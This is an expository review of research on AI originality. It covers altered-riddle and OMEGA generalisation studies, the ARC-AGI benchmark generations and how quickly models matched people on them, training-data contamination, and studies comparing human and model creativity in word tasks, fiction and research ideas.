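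Models still measurably favoured familiar answers in 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the plain answer is correct. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human volunteers did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals.

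Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. The more exactly a model could recite a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse on the altered version. In most of their mistakes on altered riddles, the models invented a trick that wasn't there, which fits poorly with the idea that they lack invention.

The models answered without extended reasoning, which had helped most in the o1 study, so the experiment probably understates what they could do. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually switched to the plain reading when it should have. The familiarity effect evidently varies a good deal between models of the same generation.

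### Harder versions, combinations and new strategies

Ciphers and riddles test whether a model can ignore a familiar answer. Mathematics problems can test whether it can go beyond the methods it has practised, which is closer to discovery. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *OMEGA*, around Boden's typology of creativity. They wrote 40 problem generators in areas such as algebra and geometry, trained a model on one set of problems and tested it on another that differed in a controlled way.

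| Kind of generalisation | Training problem | Test problem | Typical result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same skill on a harder case | Count the rectangles that fit inside an octagon | Do the same for a twelve-sided figure | Clear gains, but smaller on geometry |
| Compositional: two skills together | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | Little gain |
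| Transformative: a different strategy | Count five-letter words from a fixed stock of letters, case by case | Count *n*-letter words from *n* − 1 copies each of three letters | Near zero in most settings |

The last row is an example of a change of strategy. Going through cases is impractical when *n* can be any number. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ strings of length *n* made from the three letters and subtract the three that use only one letter, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

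Sun and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems raised its score on harder logic puzzles by 53 percentage points, and on harder geometry by 8. When they trained it on two skills separately, it often solved more than two-thirds of the problems for each skill, but its score on problems that needed both rarely rose by more than a few points. Its score on problems that needed a new strategy mostly stayed near zero. In one case, finding the rank of a matrix, the untrained model already solved 70% of the unusual problems, and training on the standard method cut that by 30 points.

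Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, without extra training. All four did well on the simplest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero on the most complex. Arithmetic slips were only part of the cause. In DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts at matrix rank problems, calculation made up about 65% of the text on the easiest problems but under 40% on harder ones, as guesses replaced it.

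Later work changes how these zeros should be interpreted. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) sampled 100 of the problems meant to require a new strategy and gave them to a model of similar size. The model solved 42 before any reinforcement learning, and no version of it solved 34, which came mainly from two types of problem. On the problems that combine two skills, the model solved 56% within 32 attempts, and 60% after a change in training designed to encourage varied solutions. Counting a problem as solved after one success in 32 attempts is more generous scoring, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 results. Even so, the category labelled as hardest includes many problems that a small model can already solve, along with others that it can't.

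The variety of examples matters too. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model. One was trained on 50,000 worked solutions chosen for the variety of their strategies, and the other on 50,000 similar ones. Both then had the same reinforcement learning. On unseen OMEGA problems, the first solved 45.4% within 64 attempts and the second 39.4%. The reinforcement learning included some problems from OMEGA's unfamiliar categories, so this was not a pure test of unseen strategies. It still suggests that narrow generalization is to be expected after narrow training.

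Sun, Cao and colleagues, who also created OMEGA, found a similar order of difficulty in programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), they trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. A model that had practised separately with a rotating box and a rotating object could handle scenes with both. It did poorly when a scene required a different kind of insight, such as noticing that certain starting positions make the ball repeat the same path forever. The models combined skills better than those in the first OMEGA experiments, but still did poorly at finding new strategies.

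### Putting familiar steps together

Much human invention combines known parts, so it matters whether models can learn to combine. They often seem unable to because errors in individual steps compound. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently, it completes the task with probability 0.7²⁰, or about once in 1,250 attempts. A researcher who gave it 128 attempts would probably see none succeed and might conclude that the task was beyond it. At 95% per step, the model would succeed more than a third of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, some tasks on which a model had failed all 128 attempts became reliably solvable because the individual steps had improved.

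Getting better at single steps does not always make a model much better at combining them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on single operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list at a given position. They trained another copy on sequences, where each operation starts from the result of the last. The first copy got better at single operations but barely improved on sequences, while the second improved at both. This held for three models of four to eight billion parameters.

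The gap was widest when the work split into branches that the model had to merge later. The copy that had practised single operations was almost perfect on them, but its accuracy fell close to zero on the merged tasks as they grew longer. Multiplying the accuracies of the steps in isolation, as above, makes this hard to explain. He and colleagues think part of the reason is that a long calculation passes through intermediate results that never come up when a model practises steps one at a time, so the model has to apply familiar steps in unfamiliar situations.

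They also compared reinforcement learning with training on worked solutions, which is closer to pure imitation, using problems of limited length for both. The model trained on worked solutions did well on problems of that length but much worse on longer ones, while reinforcement learning carried over better. So the claim that a model is confined to what it has seen may be more accurate for learning by imitation than for learning in general. There is a separate dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that a model lacked altogether.

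Another approach leaves the model mostly unchanged and changes what it has to handle at one time. Language models usually work inside a harness, a program that decides what text the model receives and acts on what it writes. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested a harness that stores a long document outside the model. The model writes code to cut the document into pieces and sends the pieces to fresh copies of itself. They trained an open 30-billion-parameter model only on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, it trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens and was tested on texts of 2 to 4 million. With the harness, its score on long tasks rose roughly in step with its score on short ones. Without it, the model learned the short tasks well but improved much less on the long ones.

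Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by saying that every call to the model is familiar even though the whole task is new. If they are right, the premise could hold for each call and still fail for the system as a whole. But by "familiar" they mean a prompt that the model can handle sensibly, whether or not it resembles anything in training, so their explanation is rather easy to satisfy. In another test, a model that had practised finding documents in a similar writing style carried the approach over to finding similar mathematics problems. The new tasks shared a structure with the old ones, however, so the experiment tested whether a model can reuse a way of dividing up work, not whether it can devise a new one for a problem that nobody knows how to divide.

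### A slope with no proven wall

If learning from examples set a fixed limit, success on some kind of task should stay at zero no matter how large the model is, how long it trains or how many attempts it gets. None of these experiments has found such a task. The nearest candidates are the 34 OMEGA problems that every version of a seven-billion-parameter model failed to solve, but those failures show only what a model of that size could not do in a limited number of attempts. The arithmetic of long tasks also calls for caution, because a low but rising chance of success can look exactly like an impossibility. Kamb and Ganguli's theorem is the only one here that confines a model to its examples, and it applies to a perfect learner that no useful image generator resembles.

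Nobody has proved that there is no limit either. Problems that need a new strategy have been the hardest for models in every study that separated them out, and results from small models cannot show whether larger ones will gradually improve on them or stall. A convincing test would give the same set of these problems to models of increasing size, trained on the same data. If the success rate stayed flat on these problems while it rose on everything else, that would be good evidence of a limit.

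Good evidence shows that models do worse on rarer material, but rarity is different from novelty. Decoding a message is an imitation task, since anyone with the key gets the same answer, yet models make more mistakes when the message is improbable. By the same reasoning, AI should be slow to master routine work that seldom appears in writing, such as the paperwork of an obscure trade. Proving a new theorem may be easier for AI if the proof takes many common steps in an unusual order, provided that it can carry out a long chain of steps without a mistake.

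## Tests built from problems the model has not met

If unfamiliarity alone makes a task hard for AI, benchmarks made of unfamiliar problems should have lasted longer than benchmarks made of exam questions. The best-known benchmark of unfamiliar problems is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet released in 2019. It has gone through three generations, and AI has caught up with people on each.

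### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet designed the puzzles around a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. For example, a program could store every situation it met in a video game and respond to each new one by copying the action from the most similar stored situation. With enough data it would play very well and be useless at anything else. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years of practice and beat top players. Within days after it opened to the public, weaker players found strategies that reliably beat it.

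He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system's result on each task is roughly

*skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*,

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test differs from anything the system or its developers could prepare for. Suppose two systems start with the same priors and reach the same skill at the same task, but one needs ten times as much experience. The other is then more intelligent, by a factor of nearly ten if the priors are small.

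*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) makes the fair objection that the everyday notion of intelligence probably covers more than efficient learning. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could build tests on, and did not claim that his was the only true one.

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair the same unstated rule, such as "objects fall down", turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles need no language or schooling. They draw on a basic sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry, which some developmental psychologists think people are born with. Each puzzle is unique, and the organisers keep the official test puzzles secret from developers.

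The ARC score is the share of puzzles that a system solves. It doesn't measure priors or experience, because the design is supposed to keep both small. A developer who found a way to practise for ARC on a large scale could therefore raise a system's score without making the system better at learning.

### Three generations of puzzles

The first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, resisted automation for five years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20% by searching through possible programs. By early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score was still about 34%. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

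Progress came from systems that worked on each puzzle for a while before answering. Some reasoned step by step or searched for a program that fitted the examples, and others used the examples to adjust their own parameters. The best competition entry of 2024 reached 55.5%. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88%, above the nominal human baseline, at $20,000 per puzzle. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting, so the preview's scores did not reflect what customers could buy.

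*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that models that answer without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmark. These poor results are good evidence that pretraining on text does not by itself prepare a model for unfamiliar puzzles. But the reasoning models had the same sort of pretraining, so developers were able to add whatever it had not provided.

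ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. Chollet and colleagues tested about 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. On the average puzzle, 75% of attempts succeeded. No AI system scored above 3% in May 2025. By Christmas the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Entrants in the ARC Prize competition, who must run their systems offline on limited hardware, took a year longer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their best score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

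ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game has several levels that introduce new mechanics. A level's score is the typical human number of actions divided by the player's, squared. If people need 10 actions and an AI needs 20, it gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio further lowers the scores of systems that try everything until something works.

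The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed in the spring with 0.43% and 0.18%.

The foundation contrasted these figures with its finding that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people from a panel of about ten finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried one of the games finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% under the official rules. The gap between people and AI in the spring was still very large, but about half as wide as the 100% figure suggests.

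The gap closed within nine months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on games that the foundation keeps off the public web, using the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's own memory features, which also preserve the model's private reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that by early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with memory features and 70.3% without them, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard set-up with 81.2%.

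### How models failed the games, and what changed

Because ARC-AGI-3 records every move, researchers can see how a model goes wrong. ARC Prize staff went through 160 replays and reasoning records for ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found three common failures:

- *Seeing an effect but missing the rule.* In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed that one control rotated a container and that another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container first and then dip it to reproduce the target picture.
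- *Mistaking the game for a familiar one.* The models kept explaining new mechanics as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, and wasted its moves testing that idea.
- *Winning a level without understanding it.* Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported its character. That was wrong, and it never recovered on the second level, where it had to push shapes into place.

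Mistaking a new game for Breakout resembles the errors models made on altered riddles, where they gave the familiar trick answer to a question that no longer had a trick. In both cases, training led the models to strongly favor a wrong guess, and they could not reliably notice that it had failed.

GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact symbolic models, using its own shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. One note gave the current level, the position of a rotating part and the lengths of the moving pieces. Another listed a sequence of changes to make to two of those pieces. To write down how the parts affect each other, a player must first find the kind of rule that Opus 4.7 missed in the paint game.

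ARC Prize also ran Astra in a separate set-up where it could execute code. In a maze game it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols as those appeared. It also wrote a script that checked its predictions against what it saw. This helps directly with the third failure, since a false theory that happened to win one level will soon make a wrong prediction.

Notes alone probably don't explain the jump. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar but less precise notes, and Astra may simply reason better. But the same model gained 37 points when it could keep its private reasoning between moves, so memory mattered a lot.

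### How long exams lasted by comparison

Two well-known exam benchmarks allow a rough comparison. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from real exams. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, has graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 78% on GPQA's hardest subset, outscoring the PhD holders OpenAI recruited to take it.

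| Benchmark | Released | Human result | Early AI result | AI near human level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | About 90% (estimate for experts) | 44% | March 2023, at 86% | 2½ years |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 65% (experts in the subject) | 39% | September 2024 | 10 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 20% | December 2024, at 88% | 5 years |
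| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 75% of attempts | 3% | December 2025, at 75% on public puzzles | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 48% (estimated average on public games) | 0.5% | By early December 2026, at 99.9% | Under 9 months |

ARC-AGI-1 is the best evidence that unfamiliar problems take longer to automate. It appeared ten months before MMLU and fell almost two years after it, although its puzzles are far easier for people. The later rows don't support this view. Models started with much lower scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 than on GPQA, yet those tests fell about as quickly. They also came out later, when progress was faster, so five rows aren't enough to show how much of any difference is due to novelty.

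### Problems from before and after the cut-off

Saturation dates also do not show whether a model had seen the questions in training. One check is to compare its scores on problems from before and after its training cut-off, the date its training text ends. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the engineer Horace He gave it easy problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, and recent problems may be harder, but a difference that large suggests that GPT-4 had memorised at least some of the old solutions.

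In a better-controlled comparison in 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. So contamination had inflated some scores, but the strongest models could solve new problems of this kind.

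ARC's secret test puzzles were meant to prevent memorisation, but the foundation thinks developers got round them, perhaps unintentionally. A model can invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles would no longer be very different from puzzles the model had seen. The foundation's evidence is a reasoning record from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

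That record shows that ARC material was in the training data, but not how much of the score came from practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, went further, concluding that the reasoning of leading models was still limited to areas where they had enough knowledge. That conclusion may have been fair in January 2026, but it fits less well with the results on ARC-AGI-3.

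For the third generation, the foundation published 25 games and held back 110 others, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Astra's scores come from the held-back games, so a model could not have achieved them by memorising the public games. Outsiders can't check whether a developer also trained its models on home-made games in the same style. But such a developer would have had to guess at mechanics it had never seen, and a model that handles those mechanics after practising on different ones has generalised to some extent.

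OpenAI cites a demonstration by the business-school professor Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game that came out after the model's training cut-off. The game is a sequel, though, so the model could have read a lot about the first game.

### What else moves the dates

Chollet and colleagues' guideline for choosing tasks is "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the foundation calls the gap it measures a moving target that makes new versions necessary. A benchmark built this way will start with low AI scores whatever its subject. A collection of familiar chores that models of the day got wrong, such as counting letters, would also have shown a large gap. The low first scores are therefore no evidence that novelty is the obstacle. The time models take to saturate a test is better evidence, though it also depends on how far beyond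 current systems the designers aimed.

ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI systems for five years. Its designers could not have chosen the puzzles to defeat the language models of 2023, because they released the test in 2019. But some of the puzzles were weaker tests of reasoning than they looked. Chollet and colleagues report that 49% of the hidden puzzles were solved by at least one entry in the 2020 competition, mostly by brute-force search.

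A model's score can depend heavily on the software used to test it. OpenAI was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, scored low on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low scores to the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

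Results from tailored set-ups are harder to interpret. With software that researchers at Duke University had built for the series, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test it against events in the game and use it to plan. The ~99% score covers only the public games, on which the foundation's own demonstration program scores 100% by replaying human moves.

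According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet now accepts settings that are available to every customer and that nobody developed for the benchmark. This is a sensible standard, and Astra's 99.9% meets it. Without the memory features, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still above the average tester's estimated score, even though Astra played harder games than the ones used for that estimate.

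How quickly a benchmark saturates also depends on how many people work on it and how much they spend. The first ARC competition offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, while the 2026 contests offered $2 million and drew 8,466. Four leading laboratories began publishing ARC scores for their new models only in 2025. ARC-AGI-1 therefore lasted as long as it did partly because it was neglected. Neglect can't be the whole explanation, because the laboratories were spending heavily on general-purpose models all along, and those models ought to have got better at puzzles that children can do.

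Astra's standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus a small bonus for a win. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how fast such costs can fall. Frieder's system ran an open model offline on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents tried short runs of actions, kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and did no further training on the test games.

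That method suits the games unusually well. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single move can settle a question about the rules. Each game also has a fixed way to win, and the player learns at once when a level is complete. A biologist who tests a guess may wait months for an ambiguous answer, and a founder gets no equally clear signal of progress. ARC Prize makes the same reservation about its benchmark and does not treat Astra's score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

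### New inputs with known answers

An ARC puzzle is unfamiliar to the model, but its author knows the solution and at least two testers have found it before any AI is tested, so solving it is an imitation task.

On ARC, new inputs clearly delayed automation for models that answered straight away, but the delay shrank once models could reason at length, take notes and test their guesses. This is useful evidence about ordinary work, which is full of new inputs.

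ARC-AGI-3 provides much less evidence about whether a system can produce something nobody has produced before. A player has to discover rules, which is part of what scientists do, but someone wrote those rules and made sure that people could find them within about 20 minutes. A scientist doesn't know whether a question has an answer, or whether it is the right question. The First Proof problems, research questions that mathematicians had answered but not yet published, come closer to discovery, though the person setting each problem knew that a proof existed. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas.

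Scores on new inputs can even be misleading about the order in which tasks are automated. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on games that members of the public play for a few minutes in a testing room. By then it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades.

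## Originality in writing, ideas and art

A program can instantly check the answer to an ARC puzzle, but people have to judge whether a poem is fresh or a research proposal deserves a year of someone's work, and they often disagree. Both versions of the claim about invention predict that AI will be slow to master such tasks, the strong version because they demand novelty and the weak version because their results are hard to check. Slow progress alone therefore can't show which version is right. It is more useful to ask whether the difficulty for models lies in making something new or in making something good.

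### How researchers score originality

Psychologists test *divergent thinking*, the ability to find many different answers to an open question. In the Alternate Uses Task, people list unusual uses for a common object. For a brick, building a house is an ordinary use, and holding down papers is slightly more unusual. Raters can score the answers by hand, researchers can count how many other people gave each one, or a program can measure how far each use is in meaning from the object.

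The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near it. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the words have little to do with each other. The score is

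100 − 100 × (average similarity of the 45 pairs).

"Rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart in meaning than "shoes" and "soccer". *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 80.86 in pooled results from 26,585 people, which means a typical pair of words had a similarity of about 0.19.

For stories and research proposals, researchers usually ask readers to rate or compare texts without telling them who wrote each one. These ratings can reflect quality as well as novelty. They are also noisy, and *HindSight* (2026) notes that expert reviewers of research ideas agreed particularly poorly on novelty.

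All these methods score one output at a time, so they don't measure the diversity of a set. To measure that, researchers average the similarity between every pair of outputs, or sort the outputs by their main idea and calculate an *effective number of ideas*, e^(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of outputs that use each idea. Three equally common ideas give 3, and the number falls towards 1 as one idea's share approaches 100%.

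An invented example shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. Suppose 100 people each name one use for a brick. Thirty say a doorstop, 20 say a paperweight, two say a bed warmer heated in the oven, and one says red pigment, made by grinding the brick up. An answer's rarity score is the percentage of those people who did not give it. Researchers then collect ten answers from new people and ten from a model.

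| | Ten people | Ten answers from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Doorstop (3), paperweight (2), and five other uses that 5 of the 100 had each named | Pigment (8), bed warmer (2) |
| Average rarity score | 84.5 | 98.8 |
| Different ideas | 7 | 2 |
| Effective number of ideas | 6.3 | 1.6 |

Every answer from the model scores higher for originality than every answer from a person, so someone who asks once will get a more original suggestion from it. But an agency that asks it for ideas for ten clients will sell the same idea to eight of them.

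### People and models on divergent thinking

Early results favoured machines. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) reported that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the word task. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 people and found it more original on each of three tests.

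Larger studies find a smaller lead for the models. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025, taking 500 word lists from each model. Several models beat the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of people. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* likewise reports that models were no more creative than people on average and that people were ahead at the top end. The comparison with the top half is a little unfair to the models, because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose that half by its scores on the same test. Its average was bound to be high, and some of those people were just lucky. A fair comparison would also have used the better half of each model's lists.

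The models repeated words far more often than people did, which the averages don't show. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. GPT-4, which scored higher, used "microscope" in 70% and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among people was "car", in 1.4% of lists. These real data show the same pattern as the brick example, but they compare one model with thousands of different people. Nobody knows how much one person would repeat themselves if they took the test 500 times and forgot it each time.

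Newer and larger models have not changed these results much. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and collected 700 ten-word lists from each. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, both on the lists and when the models wrote film synopses. The list test itself may explain part of this, since scores can rise little once all ten words are unrelated.

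It is also unclear what a model's high score means. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) argue in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* that the word task measures only novelty. They compare models with two programs that are not creative in any ordinary sense, one that draws random words from a dictionary and one that uses knowledge of how the scoring works. On a revised task that also measures whether the words are appropriate, smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel answers.

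### Stories, style and pictures

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was). Writers who had done badly on a word task gained most, and those who had done well gained almost nothing.

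Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike, moving a story closer to the average of its group by about a tenth of the range found among unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower choice. The shift was small, but it came from three-sentence suggestions that the writers were free to ignore. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports a related pattern among people who gave AI more of the creative work. Their stories mixed more genres (4.07 on average, against 3.45 without AI) but drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime.

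Whether AI can write as well as a trained author depends heavily on how developers prepare the model. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers who had, or were working towards, a master's degree in creative writing. The writers and models produced passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The judges, 28 trained writers and 516 general readers, chose between two passages at a time without knowing the source of either.

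When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. Their odds of choosing the AI passage for quality were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. General readers already preferred the AI passages for quality. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on one author's complete works at a time. After that, the trained writers chose the AI passage an estimated 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for closeness to the author's style. General readers chose it 70% and 80% of the time. An AI detector flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones, and fine-tuning removed much of the cliché that trained readers disliked. The median cost was $81 per author.

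In interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), some of the trained writers described losing confidence in their own judgement of what good writing is. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that the passages were more than parody because their content was new. But success depended on matching an existing voice, so the task was closer to imitation than to producing something novel. The study is good evidence that short literary imitation could be automated by 2025, but weak evidence about whether a model could develop an original voice.

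The models in that study are now old. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with a model tuned for fiction. The general assistants did well on consistency and clarity within a scene, but the tuned model was much better at holding back explanation until the story needed it. The proposed reason is that developers train assistants to answer questions and clear up uncertainty, whereas a novelist has to keep questions open.

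Research on visual art shows a pattern similar to the story experiments. A 2024 study by Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee examined more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. After artists adopted image generators, they produced about 25% more work, and viewers marked it as a favourite more often. Over time, the most novel subjects became more novel as a few artists used the tools to explore, but the average subject became less novel as most artists produced more of what already existed.

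### Research ideas, before and after someone tries them

Research proposals allow a stricter test than stories, because someone can carry them out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 experts in language processing to write one proposal each. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, removed near-duplicates and picked the best in a tournament. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them blind. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the human ideas scored 4.84. Reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could have been due to chance.

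In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers without saying where it came from. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their idea and writing a short paper, and could change only details of the experiments. New reviewers then scored the results blind.

| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
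|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ones on every measure. With only 43 projects, the gaps that remained at the end could be due to chance. Novelty scores fell too, although the core ideas had not changed, so some of the first reviewers' enthusiasm was for how the proposals looked on paper. But the AI ideas ended up rated about as novel as the human ones, and their effectiveness scores fell nearly twice as far as their novelty scores, so a lack of novelty was not their main problem.

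Studies of newer models find similar weaknesses. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected over 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals overlapped with these papers in ideas about 18% as much as the papers overlapped with one another. Models often chose the same problems as people but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

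This measure seems to penalize originality, since a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. To address this objection, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals blind. The proposals whose ideas matched no human paper got the lowest ratings, and the AI proposals as a group trailed the human papers most on expected success. Experts can misjudge ideas that are ahead of their time, as Semmelweis's colleagues did, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap. A better reason for caution is that at least three of the six models were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families.

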